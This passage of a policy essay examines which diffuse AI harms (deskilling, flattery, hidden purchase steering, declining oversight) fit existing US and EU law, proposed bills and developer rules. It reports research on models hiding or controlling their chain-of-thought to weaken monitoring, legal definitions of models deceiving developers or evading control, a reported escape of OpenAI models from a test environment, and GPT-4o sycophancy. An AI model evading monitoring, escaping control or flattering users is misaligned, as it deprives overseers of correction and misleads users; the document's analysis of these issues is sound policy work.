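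The directive may not cover what a chatbot says, because its preamble states that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could compare its chatbot's replies to that article. A claimant would do better to challenge how the software works, for example its failure to respond to signs of distress, than to challenge a single piece of advice.

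### Free speech and Section 230

American companies have made the same argument about products. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that it is not liable for criminals' use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). OpenAI can cite a 1991 decision about two people who became seriously ill after relying on a book to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

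Section 230 is less useful to a chatbot's maker than to a social media company, because it applies only to information that somebody else provides. Meta can argue, as it has in challenging the Los Angeles verdict, that the claimant was addicted to other people's content, not to its platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). But when ChatGPT composes a reply, OpenAI's own system produces the words. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The defence would be stronger if a chatbot only quoted a web page.

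The Regional Court of Munich made a similar distinction in a case described in Techdirt's *liability* posts. Google's AI summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims. The publishers could identify themselves as the victims of a particular falsehood, which someone with a diffuse harm cannot do.

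Where Section 230 does apply, it now offers less protection from the cost of a lawsuit. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *California v. Meta* that the section is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company therefore cannot appeal immediately if a court refuses to dismiss a case on this ground. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will face long and expensive cases. Small websites may well remove lawful posts to avoid them. But longer cases give claimants more time to obtain companies' internal research, which may be the only good evidence of a gradual effect.

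The First Amendment is the more serious obstacle. In the lawsuit over the Character.AI chatbot, Judge Anne Conway was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She let product claims go ahead if they concerned the app's design, but not if they concerned the ideas it expressed. The company later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

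There are reasonable arguments on both sides of whether a chatbot's reply is its company's speech. Engineers choose the chatbot's training and instructions, much as an editor sets a newspaper's style, but nobody at the company chose or even saw the particular reply. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether a platform still expresses anything if it leaves decisions about content to an AI. A federal judge in San Jose has since held that the First Amendment protects a platform's decision to block content but not its decision to recommend it. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticises this distinction.

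The two defences conflict, because claiming a chatbot's replies as its own expression makes it harder for a company to argue that somebody else provided them. The company could still rely on its users' right to receive the replies, which doesn't require it to be the speaker.

If judges decide that chatbots' replies are speech, diffuse harms will be harder to regulate than fraud or defamation, because diffuse harms often come from lawful statements. A state could probably require a chatbot to remind users to take breaks without dictating its replies about politics. An order to flatter users less is harder to classify, because it would change the chatbot's replies without favouring any political view.

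### Choosing a remedy for a loss that is spread thin

Suppose a court accepts that a chatbot caused 10,000 cases of depression and that each costs €5,000 to treat, or €50 million in total. If the court divided that sum equally among all 210,000 users with depression, each would receive about €238. Those the chatbot made ill would get less than a twentieth of their costs, and most of the money would go to people whose depression the chatbot had not caused. The company would still pay the right total, which would give it a reason to prevent the harm.

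An abatement fund would be a more useful way to spend the same €50 million. It could pay to treat 10,000 people who need help, without proof of why each became ill. For deskilling, a fund could pay for tutoring or for doctors to practise without AI. In New Mexico's case against Meta, most of the fund was for treatment. However, the people a fund helps may not be the people the defendant harmed.

Changing the design can prevent far more harm than either payment would repair, though it doesn't help people who are already depressed. If a safer version of the chatbot had an R of 1.01, it would cause 2,000 cases a year instead of 10,000. To order a change, a court would need evidence about which feature to change and a way to check that the company had changed it. The order would also have to survive a free-speech challenge.

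Disclosure is the least intrusive remedy. American courts accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product more readily than restrictions on speech. If a warning persuaded a tenth of average users to stop, it would prevent about 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, or none if those users all switched to an equally harmful rival. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that warnings may be especially weak against flattery. Publishing a company's test results may do more good than warning its users, because researchers and regulators can then compare products and find out which features cause the harm.

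Paying for repair is a problematic remedy when the harm is a change in people's beliefs. A court could order a company to correct a false statement about vaccines, but it could hardly set up a fund to move a million people's views on defence spending back to where they had been, because the state would then be trying to steer their opinions too.

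## Which harms remain without a legal home

The table applies the five questions to seven harms, using the most favourable American or EU law as of December 2026. Each answer assumes that the harm has passed the earlier questions, so a harm can affect a protected interest even if nobody has yet shown a loss. The last column shows whether a claimant would still need better evidence, a change in the law, or both.

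| Harm | 1. Loss | 2. Protected interest | 3. Who may act | 4. Cause | 5. Remedy | First failure | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive decline in minors | Not shown | Health | States | Population data might show it | Treatment, redesign | Question 1 | Evidence |
| Skill loss in working professionals | Disputed | None for the skill itself | States, on behalf of patients | Hard to separate from age and lack of practice | Practice without AI | Question 1 | Both |
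| Hidden steering of purchases | Provable from prices | Property, consumer choice | Regulators, consumer organisations | Provable for buyers as a group | Injunction | None | Nothing |
| Slow opinion change through flattery | A change, but not clearly a loss | None for opinions | Consumer organisations, over time spent | Hard to prove | Less flattery | Question 1 | Both |
| Convergence or decay of public knowledge | Early signs | EU duties to assess risks | European Commission | Many contributors | Uncertain | Question 1 | Both |
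| Citizens' loss of economic and political leverage | Not shown | None | Nobody in court | Many lawful decisions | No obvious order | Question 1 | Both |
| Declining ability to check AI systems | Early but credible evidence | Only for some systems | Regulators | Partly traceable | Testing, access to records | Question 2 | Law |

### The close calls

If researchers found a lasting, general loss of memory or reasoning among children who use chatbots, a state could sue over the harm to their health, much as New Mexico sued Meta. So far, researchers have found only that some students learn less when a chatbot gives them the answers. To cover that narrower loss, a judge would have to stretch the concept of public welfare or of an interest in education.

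The evidence about professionals is mixed. Polish doctors seemed to get worse at working without an AI tool, but Norwegian doctors did not. Even if a radiologist could prove that using such a tool had lowered her unaided accuracy from 90% to 80%, she would have no obvious claim against its maker, because the EU's product liability rules do not count a lost skill as damage and she may be earning as much as before. The law does protect her patients' health, but a patient whose tumour she missed could rarely show that she would have found it before her skill declined.

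Hidden steering of purchases has a legal home because it costs people money. Suppose a shopping assistant secretly favours kettles whose makers pay its owner a commission. Of 10,000 shoppers, 3,000 buy one of these kettles, but only 2,000 would have with a neutral assistant. If each kettle costs €15 more than an equally good rival, the extra 1,000 buyers together lose €15,000. Each of the 3,000 has only a one-in-three chance of being among those 1,000, so individual claims for compensation could fail. But a consumer organisation in the EU can seek an injunction without identifying the extra buyers, and in the United States the FTC can add up many small losses. If the favoured kettles were just as cheap and good, the American claim would be weak. The EU claim might survive because EU consumer law protects the consumer's decision itself.

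More data may not help with slow opinion change, because no measurement can show that Marta's new opinion on defence spending is worse than her old one. The law could avoid this problem by treating the manipulation as a wrong in itself. English law already treats trespass this way. Someone who walks across a field without permission commits a wrong even if they damage nothing. But the current rules that come closest to covering Marta's case either protect her decisions as a consumer or require significant harm.

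Better evidence, such as a measured decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, could show that public knowledge had decayed. Convergence on the same answers counts as a loss only if those answers are wrong or people become worse at correcting them. Even if a regulator showed such a loss, the DSA would require each large service to assess only its own contribution.

The law protects ways of influencing employers and governments, such as voting and joining a union, but does not guarantee that they will work. A union whose members all lose their jobs to software still has all its legal rights. Competition law limits some concentrations of economic power, but a thousand firms that automate independently do not break it. Labour's falling share of income does not show that citizens are losing leverage over employers and governments, and even perfect evidence of that loss would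 not fill this gap in the law.

It is also unclear what a judge could order. Chin (2025) observes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that this kind of harm is hard to prevent at its source because people want capable AI. A court could hardly forbid every firm from buying useful software.

### Losing the ability to check AI systems

A society can become less able to find out what its AI systems are doing, either because the systems become harder to inspect or because people become worse at inspecting them. There is already evidence that systems are becoming harder to inspect.

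Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make this monitoring less useful. The first is solving problems without writing out the reasoning, which improves with better basic training and some changes in a model's design. The second is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for good results, or with training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect measures, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The company relies on this monitoring to argue that its own models are safe, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

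The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release, has reached a similar conclusion. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

There is less evidence about people. In Shen and Tamkin's small experiment, programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors. People may also lack the time to check. Smuha points out that when public authorities have large backlogs, thoroughly reviewing an AI system's suggestion can come to seem like just a delay.

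This loss can be hard to notice because it makes an organisation's records look better. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 benefit claims a day and gets 50 wrong. Officials review 200 of the decisions at random, so they see about ten of the wrong ones. Today they catch eight of those ten, but in ten years, with less experience of assessing claims themselves, they catch two. The agency's recorded errors will have fallen by 75%, although the system is as inaccurate as before.

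AI can also help with checking. Taylor and colleagues note that developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another. An AI reviewer at the agency might catch nine of the ten wrong decisions, which could more than make up for the officials' lost skill. But the agency needs some people who can work out the right answers independently, or it won't know whether the reviewer catches nine wrong decisions or five.

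The evidence is good enough for this harm to pass the first question provisionally, with earlier models as the baseline. It fails the second because the law protects the ability to check AI only in particular settings. The EU's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk systems, including many that decide on benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations that use these systems will have to assign competent staff to oversee them. The EU has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Even then, the rules will protect oversight only of individual high-risk systems, so they will not help if programmers across the economy can no longer check the code that AI writes for ordinary businesses.

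Failing to check an AI system also makes other harms harder to prove. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability. For example, a customer who suspects an assistant of hidden steering needs to find out why it recommended a particular kettle. If neither the assistant's maker nor a court-appointed expert can tell, the customer may lose the case even if the suspicion is correct.

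### Harms that obedient systems can cause

AI alignment researchers try to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. The loss of leverage and of the ability to check AI matter most to them, because both can occur even when every system obeys its user and the law.

Suppose 1,000 employers each tell an AI system to cut costs, and each system recommends replacing staff with software. The employers give proper notice and pay what they owe. Every system would pass a test for disobedience or deception, yet the remaining workers may lose much of their bargaining power.

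AI systems can also behave well while people are losing the ability to check them. Mills (2026) makes the related point in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. If a later model behaved badly, its developers might not find out until it had done serious damage.

An obedient system can cause some of the other harms too. A chatbot that flatters someone who enjoys flattery is arguably doing what its user wants. But people can demand a change as long as they can detect the effect and have some power over companies and governments. If they can't check AI, they may never learn that they have a problem, and even if they do learn of it, they may be unable to make anyone fix it without that power.

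Whether both of these losses are failures of alignment depends on whom the AI system is meant to serve. A system meant to serve people in general might warn them about the losses. But if an employer's AI acted in the interest of citizens in general by refusing to recommend job cuts, it would be disobeying the employer, who could replace it with one that complied. Making each system serve its own user therefore does not protect the interests that all users share.

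### What California and New York count as a catastrophe

California and New York have passed laws specifically for the most advanced AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

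The central term in both laws is "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* define in almost identical words. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

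- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

All seven harms in the table normally fall outside this definition, even on a very large scale. If 200 patients died because doctors who had lost skill missed their tumours, the death toll would be four times the threshold. But the deaths would result from many separate examinations, and the AI would have done nothing on the list.

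Hidden steering comes closest to being covered by the two laws. If it cost each of ten million customers $120, the total would be $1.2 billion, and both laws count obtaining money by false pretences as theft. But a biased recommendation is usually not theft, and millions of purchases would be hard to describe as a single incident.

Economic disruption can fall outside the definition even when it is sudden. Chin compares the gradual loss of control over AI to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. After financial firms had spent years handing trading over to algorithms, American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour. The collapse briefly erased almost $1 trillion, nearly a thousand times the threshold in the two laws. But both laws exclude falls in the value of shares, so such losses would not bring a similar crash caused by today's models within the definition. Chin also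 observes that gradual loss of control has no single defining event. Reports under California's incident procedure include the date of the incident, but a decline that took ten years would have no such date.

The two laws give limited protection to the ability to check AI. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovery in California and generally within 72 hours in New York. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The duty to report therefore does not cover a model whose reasoning has simply become unreadable, or inspectors who have lost the skills to inspect.

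Such a narrow definition is useful because a company with only days to report an incident needs to know what counts as one, and "a decline in public knowledge" would give it little guidance. Politics also played a part, since Goodwin describes SB 53 as a milder successor to a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The definition may be slow to change. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of advanced models and their developers, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. From 2028, New York's regulator can recommend changes to any part of the state's law.

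Neither California's law nor New York's lets members of the public sue over a violation of its safety duties. In California, only the Attorney General can sue, and can seek up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the Attorney General can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations.

### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A serious incident is one in which an AI system malfunctions, or is involved in some other incident, and this causes at least one of four results, even indirectly:

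- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is therefore enough, but something must also have gone wrong with an AI system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. Its examples include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. This requirement excludes most of the seven harms, because they can come from systems that work as designed.

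In one of the European Commission's examples, an AI system indirectly causes harm by wrongly classifying a patient as low risk, which leads the doctor to miss a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. But if a doctor who has lost skill misses a tumour on a day when the hospital had not planned to use the AI tool, no system has malfunctioned. An unexpected outage might count as an incident, since the draft lists temporary downtime as an example. In practice, separate rules on medical devices would govern most reports of this kind.

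The definition also requires a harmful result. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* compares it with the Act's description of systemic risks, which includes negative effects that are only "reasonably foreseeable". In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this, but that the duty may not cover some future incidents. An escape that damaged nothing, for example, might not qualify, even though it would reveal the same weakness in the developer's controls.

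Regulators can still ask questions before anyone suffers harm. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. If they are right, the Commission may have the legal power to check advanced AI but lack the practical ability.

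### Untested claims and statutory mentions

A harm may have a legal home even if no court has ruled on it. In *Bradshaw* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights accepted for the first time that foreign disinformation could engage the right to free elections, although the MPs who brought the case lost. No final ruling has yet decided whether a state can recover penalties from an AI company that misled parents about how its chatbot affects learning, but a state with good evidence might win such a claim. A claim for a lost skill under the EU's product liability rules is much weaker, because the rules list the kinds of damage they cover and a lost skill is not among them.

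The opposite mistake is to treat a harm as covered because a statute or official guidance mentions it. The European Commission's draft guidance names "the functioning of democratic institutions" as a collective interest that a "widespread infringement" of the AI Act might harm. But the Act's definition, on the Commission's *Article 3* page, limits widespread infringements to conduct that is "contrary to Union law", and the draft adds that companies need to report one only if it is also a serious incident. An employer that lawfully replaces its staff with AI meets neither condition, so it does not have to report anything, however much political influence its former employees lose.

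## What can be done about harms with no legal home

Legislators have four options when a harm has no legal home. They can create a new protected interest, or impose duties that authorities can enforce without identifying a victim. They can rely on the rules that AI developers write for their own models. Or they can leave the harm outside liability and help people and institutions cope with it. A country can combine these options, but each has different drawbacks and can fail in different ways.

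### A new protected interest

The philosopher Lani Watson argues in *The Right to Know* (2021) that people have epistemic rights, or rights to goods such as information, knowledge and truth. The law already recognises some of these rights, such as a patient's usual entitlement to her own test results. A legislature could extend the idea by giving everyone a right not to be misled by a service they use as a source of information.

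An individual epistemic right would help a voter whom a chatbot misinformed about a party's policies. It would do less for Marta, because much of what her chatbot told her about defence may have been accurate. It would also fail to cover losses that people suffer only collectively. Viljoen's *Democratic Data* objects to reforms that give individuals more control over their data, or payment for it, because companies use data to relate people to each other across whole populations. Individual epistemic rights have a similar weakness. They would not stop chatbots from all relying on the same few newspapers, because each reader might still get accurate answers.

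A right modelled on environmental rights could protect the shared good itself. Brazil's constitution gives everyone a right to an ecologically balanced environment and obliges the government and the community to preserve it for future generations. A similar right to a sound information environment would suit the knowledge collapse that Acemoglu and colleagues model, because most of the people harmed would live in the future. It would also give Brazil's public prosecutors, who can already sue over diffuse interests, a right to enforce.

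Broad rights of this kind can have practical effects. Montana's constitution guarantees a "clean and healthful environment", and in *Held v. Montana* (2024) the state's Supreme Court relied on that guarantee to strike down a law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing projects. The young people who sued still had to establish standing.

The main difficulty is deciding what "sound" means. Public knowledge has no unit comparable to the micrograms per cubic metre that a regulator can use to limit soot in city air. A government could exploit the vagueness to punish its critics, and an American court would probably block most attempts to enforce the right against speakers. A right that bound only the state would be safer. Citizens could use it to challenge a law that prevented a regulator from studying what chatbots do to local news, but it would not directly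 restrain any company.

The new right would have added nothing if judges had spent ten years applying it only to lies that fraud, defamation or election law already covered, and it would have done harm if most of the defendants had been journalists and opposition politicians.

### Public oversight without a victim

Smuha draws three mechanisms from EU environmental law, which does not leave protection entirely to people who can prove that pollution has hurt them.

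One remedy is public oversight. Developers of projects likely to significantly affect the environment must assess the effects beforehand, and the public can comment. Smuha would extend this to AI that could damage interests such as democracy or the rule of law. A benefits agency that wanted an AI system to decide claims would have to publish an assessment before designing or buying it. A disability charity could then point out that the agency had no plan for keeping staff who could assess claims themselves. Once the system was running, independent auditors could examine it, and the agency would have to publish at least their conclusions.

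Smuha also wants a public body to monitor AI's effects over time, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment. Smuha acknowledges that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but existing indices break it down into more concrete parts. Officials' ability to check AI may be easier to measure. Inspectors could slip 100 decisions they know are wrong in among the AI decisions that an agency's officials review, and count how many the officials catch. A fall from 80 to 60 over three years would be a clear warning, and one that might not show up in the agency's ordinary records.

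The remaining mechanism is to give everyone procedural rights, including people who have not been harmed. Under the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, people can ask public authorities for environmental information without giving a reason, comment on certain decisions, and go to court if an authority ignores these rights. Smuha proposes similar rights for AI in the public sector and suggests exploring them for private services that have become part of the public sphere, such as social media. The draft AI Act of 2021, which Smuha criticised, gave the public no right to complain to a regulator. The final Act lets anyone report a suspected breach but does not let them comment on an authority's plans before it buys an AI system.

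These mechanisms suit harms that come from many lawful decisions, because the duties apply before anyone knows whether a loss will occur, and nobody has to trace the loss to a defendant. They are probably the best option for addressing the declining ability to check AI. Monitoring would also help with any policy a country chose, since without measurements nobody could tell whether the policy was working.

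A duty to assess may change very little, however. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the main federal law on environmental assessments "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Assessments can also be slow. A White House office reported in 2020 that federal agencies had taken four and a half years on average to complete full environmental impact statements. An AI system might be several generations out of date by then. Smuha warns that no single set of rules will suit every interest, and that AI-specific rules may miss the same harm when another technology causes it. A regulator should worry if agencies have published hundreds of assessments and none has led anyone to cancel or redesign a system.

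### Limits and levies on data

In *Data Pollution*, Ben-Shahar (2018) borrows more forceful tools from environmental law to deal with personal data. He argues that when political groups used Facebook's data to target voters, the most important harm was to everyone who had to live with the election result, not to the people whose data was used. Contracts do not prevent this kind of harm because the people who agree to share their data benefit from the service, while much of the harm falls on others. Lawsuits fail because victims can rarely prove what caused their loss or how large it was.

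Ben-Shahar considers three remedies. Governments could limit what data companies collect and how they use it, and require permits for the riskiest uses. They could tax data, at rates that rise with its quantity and sensitivity. And they could make companies pay for the social cost of leaks and carry insurance against them. The tax might also apply to users, since a Facebook user with 1,000 friends exposes more information about other people than a user with 100.

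A tax is attractive because the government needs to know less. Suppose a chatbot company keeps 50 billion old messages and pays a tax of a hundredth of a cent a year on each, or $5 million a year in total. The company would have a reason to delete every message worth less to it than the tax on that message, and no official would have to decide which ones.

A tax on data would do little about most diffuse AI harms. It might make Marta's chatbot remember less about her, but tailoring arguments to personal details made little difference in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A tax on conversations would be no better, because a conversation in which a chatbot talked someone out of a conspiracy theory would be taxed as much as one in which it encouraged the theory. Ben-Shahar recognises the same problem with data, which can be used to reveal an epidemic as well as to distort an election.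 Economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon, but nobody can put a price on a distorted election. A levy would fail if companies passed the cost on to customers and changed nothing.

One of Ben-Shahar's suggestions, limiting the size of databases, applies better to AI. If large databases do disproportionate harm, a government has a reason to limit their size even where competition is healthy. The same argument could apply to a single AI model that supplied most of a country's news or medical advice, because all its users would share its mistakes and have nobody to correct them. Keeping several independent models in use would reduce that risk without anyone having to decide which answers were right.

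### What the bills before Congress would reach

Three bills before the US Congress would impose duties that do not depend on there being a victim. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them.

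The FRONTIER Act has the fewest requirements and no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage as California's law, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. If the revised bill keeps that definition, it will not cover lost skills, changed opinions or worse public knowledge. An earlier federal draft did not require the harm to arise from a single incident, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Dropping that requirement removes one obstacle to counting deaths that accumulate over years, but it does not help with a decline in public knowledge, which causes no deaths.

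The bill's reporting rules are broader because, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the four kinds of incident that developers would have to report require no harm. One is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. Regulators could therefore learn of some oversight failures before anyone was hurt, but they would not learn of a gradual loss of the ability to check models, because that is not an incident.

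The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A licensing authority could in principle consider effects on learning or public debate, but only if the law made them grounds for refusal. In a news release, Senator Adam Schiff describes the Act's aim as oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development, which suggests a focus on acute threats.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That liability would not help Marta, who is a user and not a third party, or workers who lost their jobs because an employer's AI did what the employer intended. The bill's emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep.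 Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so it would not cover a decline that takes ten years.

One provision of the bill does address a diffuse harm. It would let the regulator require developers to maintain specified levels of "meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. This would help preserve people's ability to check AI at the companies that build the most powerful systems, but not in hospitals or benefits agencies. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months.

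None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so states could still legislate on harms that Congress left out.

### Rules that developers write for their models

The companies that make the best-known chatbots have already written rules about several of these harms. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should not flatter users or encourage reliance they would not endorse on reflection. For example, Claude may write code for someone who needs a program, but if the person wants to learn programming, Claude should take that into account. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and to be cautious about promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people.

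The constitution has a section on protecting the structures that let a society discuss issues, make decisions and govern itself. It mentions two dangers in particular, illegitimate concentrations of power and the loss of people's ability to think for themselves. Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have always needed, and to refuse to help. Kulveit and colleagues similarly observe that police officers can refuse a dictator's orders.

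The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Under the spec, models also should not flatter people or encourage them to become isolated or emotionally reliant on the AI. OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

These rules cover Marta's case better than any American or EU law does. Nobody has to prove that she suffered an injury or made a decision as a consumer, and a company can change its model in weeks. The First Amendment doesn't stand in the way, because it restrains the government, not a company choosing how its own product behaves.

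A company can write a good rule and still break it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, but the company later acknowledged that it had not been testing updates for sycophancy before releasing them. Users noticed within days because the flattery was crude. They might never have noticed a slight increase, and many might have liked it. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations more favourably when the conversations could disempower them.

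Some harms can also occur when every company follows the rules it has set for itself, such as when several honest chatbots all rely on the same few sources. If a few companies decide what counts as balance for hundreds of millions of people, their rules may themselves make opinions more alike.

### Who could enforce a voluntary rule

In a letter to the Senate, campaign groups wrote that voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Customers can leave a company that breaks its rules, but those who enjoy a model's flattery have little reason to. Outside auditors could do more. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If their remit allowed it, these auditors could also compare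 each model's behaviour with its published rules.

Consumer law can turn some promises into duties. In the United States, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat a false public promise as deceptive. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can be found to have misled consumers if it breaks a code of conduct it claims to follow, the commitment is firm and verifiable, and the breach is likely to affect a consumer's decision. A promise to publish the results of a flattery test every six months would be firm enough, but a statement that Anthropic "wants" Claude to encourage independent thinking is probably too loose.

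Strictly enforcing companies' promises would give them a reason to promise less. A legislature could avoid this by requiring large developers to publish rules and test results on flattery and dependence, while letting the developers decide what the rules say. Self-regulation would not be working if the rules became vaguer every year, or if companies reported excellent scores while independent researchers kept finding flattery.

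### Using the law as a standard for AI

Some researchers would rather hold AI systems to the law than to a company's values. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when a user tells them not to. They worry about "AI henchmen", loyal systems that would commit crimes for their users if they could get away with it. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Kolt and colleagues describe a wider field that they call legal alignment. It includes making AI systems obey the law, using legal methods of interpretation to guide how they reason, and using legal concepts to make them more trustworthy.

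At least in a democracy, the law has a legitimacy that a company's values lack, because citizens can vote for people who will change it. Law-following AI would also preserve some of the influence people have over institutions. If a president ordered an AI system to cancel an election, the system would refuse, as a conscientious official might.

But a model held only to the law can still contribute to harms the law doesn't cover. It could help any number of employers replace their staff lawfully, and it could go on flattering Marta, since no law clearly forbids that. Anthropic's constitution addresses this directly, saying that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them.

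The wider idea of legal alignment could fill part of the gap. The law requires trustees and some other advisers to put their clients' interests before their own. A chatbot designed on that model would have a reason not to flatter Marta, even if flattery were legal. But it would owe that loyalty to her, not to the readers of a local newspaper that was losing its audience. Developers therefore face a choice between following only the law, which does not address these harms, and adding values of their own that no voter approved. If AI systems kept getting better at obeying the law while people's unaided skills kept falling, following the law would clearly not be enough.

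### The case for leaving these harms outside liability

Marta is a competent adult who likes her chatbot. Feinberg, whose definition of harm underlies much of this debate, argued in *Harm to Self* (1986) that the state should not use criminal law to protect such people from their own voluntary choices. Civil liability is less severe but could still take away a product she enjoys. Feinberg did accept interference with choices that are not really voluntary, so the case for intervening depends largely on whether she understands what the flattery is doing to her. The objection to paternalism is weaker where the loss falls on a shared good, since Marta cannot consent for everyone else.

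Free speech is another reason for restraint. To hold a company liable for shifting people's opinions, a court would need some idea of what those opinions should have been, and few people would trust the state to decide that on a subject like defence spending.

Liability could also discourage products that do more good than harm. Suppose an AI tutor raises the exam scores of 90 students by five points each and lowers those of ten others by the same amount. The class gains a net 400 points, but if the ten can sue and the company receives nothing for the other 90, it may withdraw the tutor. Ben-Shahar answers a similar worry about data by noting that companies can charge for the benefits they create but have no incentive to charge themselves for the harm. The tutor's maker may already earn fees from the 90. The worry is more serious when a product is free, or when its benefits spread to people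 who never pay for it.

Finally, people and products adapt. In Turkey, a chatbot called GPT Base lowered pupils' exam scores, but a version that gave hints largely avoided the problem. A law written in response to the first result might have banned chatbots from classrooms just as safer ones arrived, which is a good reason to avoid rigid rules while the evidence is changing quickly. But pupils who were at school before the improvement may not get those lessons again.

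### Strengthening institutions instead

Society can still act on harms that fall outside liability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that society needs serious institutional reform and much more resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the technology's capabilities. This develops the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected treating it like a separate species.

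Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. If slow clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, Kapoor and colleagues want to find ways to speed up the trials. They favour using many defences at once and do not argue against liability. Their approach is useful for diffuse harms because nobody has to find a defendant before strengthening a school or a hospital.

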